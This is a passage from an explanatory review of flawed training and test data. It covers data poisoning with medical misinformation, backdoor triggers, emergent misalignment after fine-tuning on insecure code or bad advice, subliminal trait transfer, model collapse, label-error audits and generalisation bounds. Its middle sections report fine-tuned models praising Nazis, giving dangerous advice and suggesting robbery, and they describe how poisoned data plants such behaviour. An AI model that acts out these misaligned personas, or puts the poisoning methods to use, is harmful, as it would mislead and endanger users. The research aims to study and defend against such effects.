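Checking a model's output against a separate source of medical knowledge did catch most of the errors. Alber and colleagues extracted the medical claims from the output and looked them up in a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drug treats which disease. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 85.7%, which implies that about one alarm in five was false. The graph's source had used an algorithm to compile its roughly 416,000 relationships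 from the medical literature, so the graph has gaps and possibly errors of its own.

The study does not settle whether the share or the number of false articles matters. TechSpot quotes the team's estimate that a similar attack on a model trained on two trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles. This assumes a constant share, with 20 times as many articles for 20 times the text. Souly and colleagues' result suggests that the number might grow more slowly, but they tested a trigger with no competing text. For a medical claim, the share of text on the same topic probably matters most. If one token in 10,000 concerns a certain drug, and falsehoods about that drug replace 0.001% of the whole dataset, they would make up about a tenth of the training text on the subject.

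### Broad changes from narrow fine-tuning

In the medical study, training on misinformation mostly led to more misinformation. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

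The headline rate of misaligned answers was 20%, measured on eight questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues chose these questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. The main control was a copy of the model fine-tuned on secure code, which did not become misaligned. In another control, the users in the training data asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and the original tests found no broad misalignment either. This suggested that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

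At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers caused misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning when the grader rewarded wrong answers, so it doesn't depend on copying text that somebody else wrote. However, the researchers had used models to write deliberately wrong answers for the fine-tuning sets. When they used text from real people, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had become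 slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on insecure code affects many models weakly or not at all. They compared copies trained on insecure and secure code, and again saw a clear difference in GPT-4o. Among 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both runs, and three others did in one. Smaller models can also become misaligned. Wang and colleagues cite work in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave 40% misaligned answers after training on bad advice.

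Schreiber and Goldstein also tracked the models during training and found that the affected ones had learned, on average, 93% of the coding task before misalignment became detectable. A developer could therefore often avoid the misalignment by stopping training early. Image classifiers similarly memorise wrong labels late in training. But how safe the early versions appear depends on the test. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

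### Personas and distance from the training data

Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning strengthens characters the model learned in pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. One feature that had grown stronger responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment.

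A plausible reason is that gradient descent strengthens a feature that makes malicious answers more probable in general, because this also makes insecure code more probable and so lowers the loss on the coding examples. Nothing in those examples penalises the feature's effects elsewhere.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object that if fine-tuning completely changed a model's character, the change should show up on all kinds of prompts. They recorded a model's internal activity on 822 test prompts before fine-tuning, and measured how far the activity for each prompt was from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the model gave more malicious answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for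 models that had not been fine-tuned. A model that was instead prompted to be evil showed no such trend.

The correlation somewhat overstates how well the method predicts single answers, because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation, and reported results from the network layer that worked best. Another experiment of theirs supports the same conclusion more directly. They rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing its content, and misalignment on the standard questions fell by 52.5% on average. However, that average includes the code rewritten as advice, where misalignment would be expected to rise if only closeness to ordinary questions mattered.

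The two explanations may both be partly right, since a model could learn a malicious persona that appears only in some contexts. Neither predicted the effect in advance. Li and colleagues describe the original discovery as an accident, and Wang and colleagues call it surprising. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards. Such measurements are useful for choosing test questions, but researchers developed them after they knew what to look for.

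### Misalignment that standard questions miss

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000 to see how much correct data would prevent misalignment. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports large drops in accuracy and safety when only 10% of GPT-4o's fine-tuning data was incorrect. The thresholds depend on the data and the test, so none is a safe limit.

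Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show how much measured misalignment depends on the test. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations instead of secure code. On the standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. They then made the questions look more like the training data by adding an instruction to answer as a Python string.

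| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, with the coding instruction | GPT-4.1, with the coding instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned |
| 90% | 25.0% misaligned | 43.3% misaligned |

Cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the data barely reduced GPT-4o's misalignment, and some remained even when only 5% of the data was insecure code. The contrast with Wang and colleagues' results makes sense if the model learns separate behaviour for separate kinds of input. Training on secure code counteracts training on insecure code because both answer the same sort of request, while training on friendly conversation mostly affects how the model behaves in conversation and leaves its behaviour around code largely unchanged.

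The boundary is easy to see in a second dataset from Dubiński and colleagues, in which 20% of the recipes were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. GPT-4o trained on this dataset gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the user in the prompt was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

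The same problem limits attempts to repair a model. Wang and colleagues trained a model that insecure code had misaligned on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, or to 0.5% when they used correct health advice instead. But Dubiński and colleagues trained similar models on up to 10,000 helpful conversations and still got misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues from the code. They also found misalignment in GPT-4.1 after training it on the educational version of the insecure code, if the test prompts mentioned education. That version was the control in the original experiment, and it had seemed aligned because nobody had tested it with that cue.

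### Traits that pass through number sequences

Developers can search a dataset for insecure code, but the training data in Cloud and colleagues' 2025 experiments on subliminal learning contained nothing visibly wrong. In one experiment, the researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student never received the instruction, but it named cats as its favourite animal more often than before. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also appeared for some animals in Qwen2.5-7B.

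In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and found the effect in Qwen and Google's Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3.1. The effect depended heavily on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small addition to them. The addition's rank sets how many independent directions of change it allows in each layer's weights.

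In one test, the teacher model had a preference for wolves. Before training on the teacher's numbers, Qwen mentioned a wolf in 8.9% of its answers about its favourite animal. After training, the figure was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. Across the animals tested, the effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the model's parameters.

Nief and colleagues suggest that the student picks up the preference for wolves as a side effect of learning to match the teacher's numbers. In their account, the instruction to love wolves slightly changes which digits the teacher produces. A very low-rank addition to the student's weights can't reproduce these changes, while a high-rank one can reproduce them without affecting anything else. At some ranks in between, the easiest way to match the digits also strengthens the student's preference for wolves. This fits earlier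 work they cite, in which training no longer passed on the preference when researchers left out the tokens on which teacher and student would have made different predictions.

The effect depended on context as much as emergent misalignment did. Qwen's standard instructions begin by telling the model that it is Qwen. At rank 32, the student trained with these instructions mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when given the same instructions, but in only 12.9% when the instructions were empty. Switching off the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

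The title's claim that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA may be too general. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot check whether the GPT-4o results have the same cause. Nief and colleagues describe the transfer as unexpected, and their explanation came after the discovery. They also trained the student models only on the teacher's numbers, so the experiments do not show how much ordinary data would weaken the effect.

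### Refitting a normal distribution to its own samples

When a model trains on another model's output, even accurate imitation can lose information. A normal distribution, or bell curve, can show how. Suppose we draw $n = 100$ numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. We calculate their mean and variance, draw the next 100 numbers from a normal distribution with those values, and repeat the process.

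With the usual unbiased formula for the variance, each generation multiplies the previous variance by a random factor:

$$\sigma_{t+1}^2 = \sigma_t^2 \times \frac{\chi^2_{n-1}}{n-1}$$

Here $\chi^2_{n-1}$ is the sum of the squares of $n-1$ independent standard normal numbers. The factor is 1 on average, so one might expect the variance to stay near 1. But factors multiply, and a rise followed by an equal percentage fall leaves a loss. For example, 1.5 and 0.5 average 1, yet their product is 0.75. The logarithm of the factor averages about $-1/(n-1)$, so the typical variance after $t$ generations is roughly

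$$e^{-t/(n-1)}$$

With 100 numbers per generation, the typical variance is 0.36 after 100 generations and 0.006 after 500. A few runs with a very large variance keep the average at 1, while the variance in nearly all the others shrinks towards zero. Larger samples slow the decline. With 1,000 numbers per generation, the typical variance is still 0.90 after 100 generations.

The mean also drifts, because each fit adds a new sampling error and the next generation is drawn from a distribution with the new mean. After $t$ generations of $n$ numbers each, the average squared error of the mean is $t/n$. For 100 generations of 100 numbers, this equals 1, the variance of the original distribution.

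Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that for any fixed sample size, the fitted variance goes to zero with probability 1 over successive generations, while the average distance from the original distribution grows without limit. They call this process model collapse. Rare items disappear first. If a fact occurs in one document in a million, a sample of a million documents has about a 37% chance of not containing it, and a model that only reproduces its training data can then never recover it.

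Another experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Fine-tuning it on Wikipedia articles lowered its perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34. The researchers then had it continue passages from the articles, fine-tuned a new copy on the continuations, and repeated this over several generations. Later models still did better than one without any fine-tuning, but their perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher than that of the first fine-tuned model. They increasingly produced text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced.

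The experiment probably exaggerates the loss of rare text. The team generated the continuations with beam search, which looks for the most probable wording and so discards unusual phrases before the next model trains. The model was also very small, and each generation's training data came entirely from the previous model. When the team kept a random 10% of the original articles in every generation, performance fell only slightly.

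### Keeping real data in the mix

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that model collapse results from assuming that synthetic data replaces real data, whereas new text on the internet accumulates alongside the old. In their experiments, model collapse no longer occurred when they added synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing the real data with it.

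The normal distribution shows why. Suppose that each generation adds 100 numbers to a pool that still contains the original 100, and that the next fit uses the whole pool. By generation $t$, the newest batch is only $1/t$ of the pool and moves the mean $1/t$ as far. The average squared error is then at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{t^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6n} \approx \frac{1.64}{n}$$

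It never exceeds this limit, however many generations follow. Adding a little new real data in each generation also works, because it repeatedly moves the mean back towards its true value. The table compares the approaches.

| Data for each fit, with $n = 100$ | Average squared error of the mean after 100 generations |
|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 1.0 |
| 90% model output, 10% fresh real data | about 0.05 |
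| The original data plus all model output so far | 0.016 |
| Only the original data | 0.010 |

Accumulation stops the collapse, but in this example adding the synthetic numbers still gives a worse estimate than using the original 100 numbers alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites earlier work that reports the same disadvantage with accumulated data, and proposes giving real and synthetic data different weights. It also cites a result that collapse does not occur if each model trains on the original data plus a small proportion of output from the latest model. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse mainly to the gradual loss of information about the real data, an explanation that fits all of these results.

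Another remedy is an outside checker, which adds information about which outputs are correct. This can work well when correctness is easy to test, as with the formal proofs in the reinforcement learning experiments, but a checker can't restore what a model has stopped producing. In the bell curve example, every number near the middle is a valid draw, so a checker that rejected only impossible values would let the variance shrink. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left filtering by people to future work. A filter for language models would need to remove mistakes while preserving rare but correct text.

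### When the share matters and when the number does

The share of flawed data matters most when good and bad examples have different answers for the same kind of input. This is why adding secure code reduces the effect of insecure code, and why including a tenth of real data limits collapse so much. Collapse also depends on the absolute size of each sample, since larger samples lose less information in each generation.

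The number of flawed examples matters more, relative to their proportion of the data, when they contain a cue that the good data lacks. Souly and colleagues' backdoors are the clearest case. Emergent misalignment is an intermediate case, because diluting the flawed data can remove the misalignment from ordinary conversation but leave much of it when the cue is present. For medical misinformation and subliminal learning, nobody has yet separated the effects of number and proportion in a comparable experiment.

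The outside information a developer needs depends on the problem. Correct examples help if they cover the inputs on which the model misbehaves, and a medical database can catch false medical claims. Neither would reveal a backdoor with an unknown trigger. To find one, the developer would need to know where the documents came from or have a way to search for the trigger. Reading the data doesn't help detect subliminal learning, but knowing which model produced the data might.

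## Audits of the datasets used for training and testing

In most of the experiments so far, researchers added the errors to the data, so they knew how many there were. In a dataset that people already use, the number of errors is unknown until someone checks. Such an audit matters most for a test set, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the test label is wrong.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) is an early survey of label errors. Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning to flag likely errors in ten test sets, had people check the flagged labels, and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. This is a minimum because nobody checked the unflagged labels. Correcting the errors did not change how models ranked on these benchmarks, although later work sometimes cites the study as evidence that corrections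 can change rankings.

### How auditors decide that a label is wrong

An auditor first needs written criteria for each category, but RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for classifying documents, had none. It contains 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice, from the files that US tobacco companies had to release in lawsuits. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, wrote the missing criteria, beginning by reading 1,000 pages from each category. When the same kind of page appeared in two categories, they usually assigned it to the one where it was more common. For example, bank cheques made up 8.8% of the "budget" pages they read and 3.8% of the "invoice" pages, so they classed cheques as budget documents.

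An audit can cover a sample of the dataset or all of it. An earlier study by Larson's group sampled 16,000 training pages and found an error rate of 9.8%, including pages that fit several categories. The new audit covered every training page and found a rate of 10.45%. The difference is larger than sampling error would explain. Some inconsistencies, such as press releases filed under both "news article" and "presentation", become visible only after reviewing many pages. But the full review took seven student volunteers about two years, and few projects can commit that much time.

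Each reviewer received batches of 1,000 pages from one category and marked every label as right, wrong or unsure. The project lead then rechecked all the "wrong" and "unsure" verdicts but only a sample of the "right" ones, so the audit is more likely to have missed real errors than to have reported false ones. Showing reviewers one category at a time may also have led them to miss errors, as it may have done with NIST's digit checkers.

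Auditors usually report how well reviewers agree. Raw agreement is misleading when most labels are right, because two people who each approve 90% of labels at random will agree 82% of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If those two reviewers agreed on 95% of labels, kappa would be 0.72. On a sample of 1,500 pages from five categories, Larson and Leach's reviewers reached 0.74, which is good but leaves many disputed cases.

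Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, checked the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a collection of street scenes used in research on self-driving cars. Annotators first marked every person they could find, because finding missing labels requires searching the whole image. For each marked figure, 11 people then answered whether it was a real human and 11 answered what it was doing. If the answers were split, 11 more people answered each question. The probability that the figure is a pedestrian is the share who said "human" multiplied by the share who said "standing or walking". If 10 of 11 say "human" and 8 of 11 say "standing or walking", the probability is about 0.66.

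With this method, the team found that at least 18% of pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. Automatic detection missed up to 66% of these errors. Asking many people reduces careless mistakes, but it works here partly because the questions contain a definition of a pedestrian. However many people reviewed RVL-CDIP, they would still have needed a rule to distinguish letters from memos.

### Wrong labels in RVL-CDIP

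Larson and Leach report that about 10.5% of the 400,000 labels are wrong. The figure combines three kinds of fault, only one of which involves a page that clearly belongs in a different category.

| Verdict | Share of all pages |
|---|---|
| No category fits the page | 5.17% |
| A different category is right | 3.84% |
| Several categories fit, including the recorded one | 1.49% |
| Reviewers could not decide (not counted as an error) | 0.98% |

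The errors are systematic and unevenly spread across the labels. About 31% of the "letter" labels are faulty, compared with 1.5% of the "resume" labels. Of the 3,878 relabelled letters, 84% became memos, and of the 2,129 relabelled invoices, 87% became budgets. Confident learning, which works best on scattered errors, found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the faulty or doubtful labels in the test set, depending on which network supplied the predictions.

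All these rates depend on the auditors' criteria. Larson and Leach themselves say the boundary between letters and memos is often unclear, and it accounts for more of the total than any other boundary. Another team might draw it elsewhere and report a noticeably lower rate.

### Near-duplicates in the training set

Larson and Leach looked for test pages that also appear in the training set. They used a network to pick the ten most similar training pages for each test page, then a second program to compare each pair's printed details and recognised text. They set the second program's thresholds using 1,472 pairs they had judged by hand. The program matched 35.2% of the 40,000 test pages to at least one training page. This figure is probably too low, because on the hand-judged pairs the program made no false matches but found only 82.9% of the true ones. The rate was almost the same, 35.4%,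 for the validation set, which developers use to choose between versions of a model. This suggests that the duplicates were already spread through the collection, in which case shuffling the pages and splitting them again would not help.

Many of these pairs are copies of the same printed form with different details filled in, rather than copies of one page. Larson and Leach count them because the layout largely determines the category. This explains why the rate is 82% for specifications and 2% for file folders. Companies receive the same forms again and again, so it is reasonable to include familiar forms when testing a system that will only ever handle those forms. However, the score is then little evidence of how well the system would handle forms from a new supplier.

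The retrained models and two published ones were 1.8 to 4.2 points less accurate on test pages without a detected duplicate. The remaining pages might have been harder, so Larson and Leach also tested models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP. The accuracy of six of these changed by between −0.6 and +1.4 points, which suggests that the pages were not harder. The control isn't perfect, however, because two of the four large language models they tested lost more than two points.

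### The identification codes

About 92% of RVL-CDIP's pages carry a serial number of the kind lawyers stamp on documents to keep track of them in a lawsuit. Larson and Leach trained a classifier on these numbers alone, using features such as a number's position on the page, its pattern of digits, and the categories of the training pages with the nearest numbers. It classified 69.2% of the test pages correctly, compared with 6.25% for guessing, probably because companies kept similar documents in the same files and numbered them together. For example, nearly all the serial numbers on handwritten pages begin with a 5.

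The codes are clearly a shortcut, but the 69% doesn't measure how much models gain from them, because the rest of the page contains most of the same information. When Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages only, image models lost 3.1 to 4.8 points. Networks that had also trained without codes scored 0.3 to 1.0 points lower than those trained and tested with them. The 11-point loss in the paper's abstract is for a single published model, Donut, whose accuracy fell from 95.2% to 84.2%.

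Models relied on the codes most where the labels were poor. The test set includes 3,553 pages that fit no category, fit several or left the reviewers unsure. On these pages, erasing the codes reduced the image models' agreement with the recorded label by 11.6 to 18.3 points, compared with 2.2 to 3.6 points on the other pages. So the codes helped models reproduce labels that the page did not support.

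### Predictions on the relabelled pages

The audit also provides direct evidence on whether models correct faulty labels by themselves. Reviewers relabelled 1,166 test pages, and Larson and Leach compared the new labels with the predictions of models trained on the uncorrected training set. LayoutLMv3, a network that uses a page's image, its words and their positions, gave the original label for 75.8% of these pages and the corrected one for 15.7%. A much simpler linear classifier, which uses only word frequencies, gave the original label for 56.8% and the corrected one for 34.6%.

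One possible explanation is copying, since 564 of the relabelled pages have a near-duplicate in the training set that may carry the same wrong label. Larson and Leach don't report the two groups separately, but their accuracy figures allow an estimate. Among test pages without a detected duplicate, LayoutLMv3 was right on 96.2% of the 22,530 with sound labels. Adding the 602 relabelled pages, scored against their new labels, brings this to 94.3% of 23,132. Its accuracy on the 602 pages is therefore

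$$\frac{0.943 \times 23{,}132 - 0.962 \times 22{,}530}{602} \approx 0.23$$

The same calculation gives the other estimates in the table. Because the published accuracies are rounded, each estimate could be off by about four points.

| Share of relabelled pages given the corrected label | All 1,166 | 564 with a duplicate | 602 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 | 15.7% | about 8% | about 23% |
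| Word-frequency classifier | 34.6% | about 12% | about 55% |

For LayoutLMv3, the result holds without duplicates, though less strongly. It still missed the corrected label on about three-quarters of the pages, while the simpler classifier gave the corrected label on roughly half of them. Duplicates may not fully explain the difference between the columns, because invoices have far more duplicates than letters and the two categories also have different kinds of error.

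The calculation for open-topped nines suggests why the more capable model did worse. The whole dataset has about 3,250 memos labelled "letter" and roughly 23,000 correctly labelled "memo". A model that could not tell the two groups apart would label them all "memo", because seven in eight have that label. LayoutLMv3 evidently found features that distinguish many of the mislabelled memos, and the codes are an obvious candidate. The word-frequency classifier hardly used the codes (erasing them lowered its score by only 0.1 points), so it had less opportunity to learn which memos were labelled "letter".

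The people who originally sorted the archive may have followed a consistent rule for letters that differs from the auditors' rule. If so, LayoutLMv3 learned a convention rather than a mistake. In either case, it learned to reproduce the labels it was given. When Larson and Leach retrained the models on corrected labels, accuracy on the corrected test set rose by 2.2 to 2.8 points.

### What 98.8% agreement implies

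The highest published score on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, by a model called LayoutLLM. This is too high for a model that corrects the labels. If 10.5% of the labels are wrong and the model disagrees with only 1.2% of all labels, then even if every disagreement falls on a wrong label, it reproduces the remaining 9.3%. In general, a model that disagrees with a share $d$ of the labels, of which a share $e$ are wrong, reproduces at least

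$$1 - \frac{d}{e}$$

of the wrong ones. Here that is $1 - 1.2/10.5$, or about 89%.

The calculation assumes that the test set has about the same error rate as the whole dataset, which it does, at 10.8%. It also assumes that the published score is right, which outsiders can't check because the model's developer has not released the trained classifier. Most importantly, it accepts the auditors' broad definition of an error, which includes pages that fit two categories, where giving the recorded label is hardly a mistake, and pages that fit none, where no answer is right. If we count only the 1,166 test pages with a definite correction, the model disagrees with the recorded label on at most 480 of them. It therefore reproduces the recorded label on at least 59% of these pages, which is still a majority but much less striking than 89%.

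Real models reproduce more faulty labels than the minimum because they also make mistakes on correctly labelled pages. LayoutLMv3 agreed with 94.8% of the recorded labels. Its published accuracies imply that it reproduced about 77% of the faulty or doubtful labels, and about 72% of those on pages without a detected duplicate.

Larson and Leach write that a model cannot be correct more often than the labels used to score it, but the experiments with random labels showed that this is not true in general. A model can be more accurate than its labels, but it can't then also agree with nearly all of them.

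### Documents from other sources

Larson and Leach tested the models on 1,002 other pages from public archives and the web. Most were created on a computer and date from after 2006, and they cover 12 of the 16 categories. The paper gives two ranges for the loss of accuracy among image-only models, 16 to 28 points in the abstract and 14 to 28 in its list of contributions. The detailed results support the abstract. Seven image models that Larson and Leach trained lost 21.6 to 27.9 points, and two published ones lost 19.1 and 16.3. Two models that use only the page's text lost 3.7 and 5.7 points.

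Part of this loss comes from the labels, not the change of source. Retraining on corrected labels reduced the gap for the seven image models to between 9.0 and 19.7 points. LayoutLMv3 lost 11.1 points when trained on the original labels and almost nothing when trained on the corrected ones. Correcting the labels raised its accuracy on the new documents from 83.7% to 97.2%, but added only 2.7 points on the benchmark's own test set. Almost all the gain came from handwritten pages. Versions trained on the original labels recognised between 16% and 31% of these pages, compared with 93% for those trained on corrected labels. Most of the harm did not show up on the original test set because that set contained the same faults as the training set.

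This comparison somewhat favours the corrected labels, because the same group collected the new documents, labelled them by its own criteria and kept only clear examples. That bias does not easily explain the handwriting result, though, because people rarely disagree about whether a page is handwritten.

### Faults that raise scores and faults that lower them

Duplicates and shortcuts inflate test scores. A wrong test label can lower the score of a model that answers correctly or raise the score of one that has learned the same mistake. On the original labels, LayoutLMv3 and Donut scored highest of the models Larson and Leach tested. They were also the only two whose scores fell when the test labels were corrected without retraining the models.

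The table shows how LayoutLMv3's score of 94.8% changes as each fault is removed.

| Change | Effect on LayoutLMv3's score |
|---|---|
| Correct the labels in training and testing | +2.7 points |
| Leave duplicated pages out of the test | −1.8 points |
| Erase the codes in training and testing | −0.3 points |
| All three | +1.7 points |

The separate effects add up to only +0.6, because the faults overlap. Pages without duplicates have more faulty or doubtful labels (13.1%, against 9.4% for the others), so bad labels cause part of the drop in score when duplicates are removed. The original score is within two points of the corrected one, mostly because the effects of large faults cancel out. Differences between models are harder to trust, because successive versions of LayoutLM are 0.2 to 0.8 points apart, while changing the program that reads the text from the scans changes a model's accuracy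 by 4.1 to 8.3 points.

Recent audits of AI benchmarks have found faults that lower models' scores and faults that raise them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks in which a model has to repair real software, and a set of tests checks whether the repair works. OpenAI published an audit of it in February 2026, which the research institute Epoch AI describes on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's tasks during training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability. In July, OpenAI audited another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

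The 59.4% can't be applied to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that models had failed. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark. This selection is an efficient way to find tests that are too strict, but it would miss most that are too lenient, since a wrong solution that passes is counted as a success. A model that has memorised the original repair can still pass a test that rejects every other correct solution, much as LayoutLMv3 matched wrong labels where a more accurate model would have predicted different ones.

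Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with recorded answers, and published a corrected version in June 2026. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. When a recorded answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong, and other models are unlikely to match the recorded answer by chance. These errors are easy to overlook while models still fail most of the problems, because a problem with a wrong recorded answer looks like one that is too hard.

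## Theorems that bound error on new data

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits, with a stated probability, how far a network's error on new data can exceed its training error. A tight bound could certify a network without a test set and might help explain why the network generalises.

### A bound for a finite set of functions

If a classifier is chosen before any data is collected and has true error rate $R$, its training error on $n$ independent examples behaves like the share of heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $R$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, gives an upper bound of $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ on the chance that the training error falls below $R$ by more than $\varepsilon$. With 50,000 examples and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is about 1 in 22,000.

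A training program chooses its function after processing the data, so it may pick one that happens to look better than it is. Suppose it chooses from a set $H$ of $|H|$ functions. The chance that at least one of them looks better than it is by more than $\varepsilon$ is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, $|H|\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the simplest generalisation bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function $h$ in $H$ satisfies

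$$R(h) \le R_{\text{emp}}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln |H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

$R(h)$ is the error rate on new data, $R_{\text{emp}}(h)$ is the error rate on the training data, and $\delta$ is the chance that the training set is so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails. The square root is the theorem's upper bound on the gap between the two error rates.

A network with a million 32-bit parameters has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so $\ln|H|$ is about 22 million. With 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the gap is

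$$\sqrt{\frac{22{,}180{,}000 + 3}{100{,}000}} \approx 15$$

Theorists call a bound vacuous if it allows a gap of 1 or more, because an error rate can't exceed 1. With this many examples, the bound stays below 1 only for networks with fewer than about 4,500 such parameters.

Now suppose that a file of 5,000 bits is enough to reproduce the trained network, in a format that somebody chose before seeing the data. There are only $2^{5{,}000}$ such files, and the gap falls to

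$$\sqrt{\frac{3{,}466 + 3}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.19$$

The bound depends on the length of the file describing the network, not on the network's number of parameters. If the file reproduces the network only approximately, the guarantee applies only to the approximate copy.

### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Counting functions is a crude measure because many parameter settings give nearly the same classifier. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is instead the largest number of points that can be arranged so that a set of functions can give them every possible combination of two labels. For straight lines in a plane, it is three. A line can split the three corners of a triangle in every possible way, but no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair.

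The resulting bound on the gap is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) points out that a neural network's VC dimension is typically at least as large as its number of parameters. With the paper's 55,000 MNIST training images, a first layer of 72 units is therefore enough to make the bound vacuous, because it has 56,448 weights.

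Rademacher complexity uses the actual training inputs. Give each input $x_i$ a random label $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, find the function in the set that matches these labels best, and average over many random labellings:

$$\mathcal{R} = E_\sigma\left[\max_{h \in H} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, h(x_i)\right]$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathcal{R}$ of a set of functions is near 0 if the functions cannot fit random labels and 1 if they can fit any labels perfectly. For two classes, error on new data exceeds training error by at most about $\mathcal{R}$, plus a small term for sampling error.

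This is why the experiments with random labels undermined bounds of this kind. Dziugaite and Roy trained a network with one hidden layer of 600 units to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. When they replaced the labels with random ones, the network still fitted 99.3% of them, which puts $\mathcal{R}$ at about 0.99. The same network trained on true labels had a test error of 1.8%, but this bound would only limit its error to about 99%, and random guessing has an error of 50%. Both measures depend on everything the network could have learned, rather than on the particular function it learns from real labels.

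### The argument against uniform convergence

All these bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means that for nearly every training set, the training error is close to the true error simultaneously for every function being considered. An obvious fix is to exclude functions that training never produces on real data, for instance by considering only networks with small weights.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested bounds based on the size of the weights. They trained five-layer networks on increasingly large subsets of MNIST, updating the parameters after every image. With $n$ training images, test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, but the bounds rose as $n^{0.68}$ because the weights grew with the training set. Ten times as much data cut the error by a factor of nearly three but made the bounds almost five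 times larger. This mismatch was smaller when the networks trained on larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that uniform convergence can fail even if the set contains only accurate classifiers that training produces. In their main example, each input has a few coordinates that indicate its class and a very large number that contain only noise. They train a linear classifier by taking one gradient step for each example. The informative coordinates contribute 4 points to the score of the correct class. The weights on the noisy coordinates are the sum of each training example's noise multiplied by its label.

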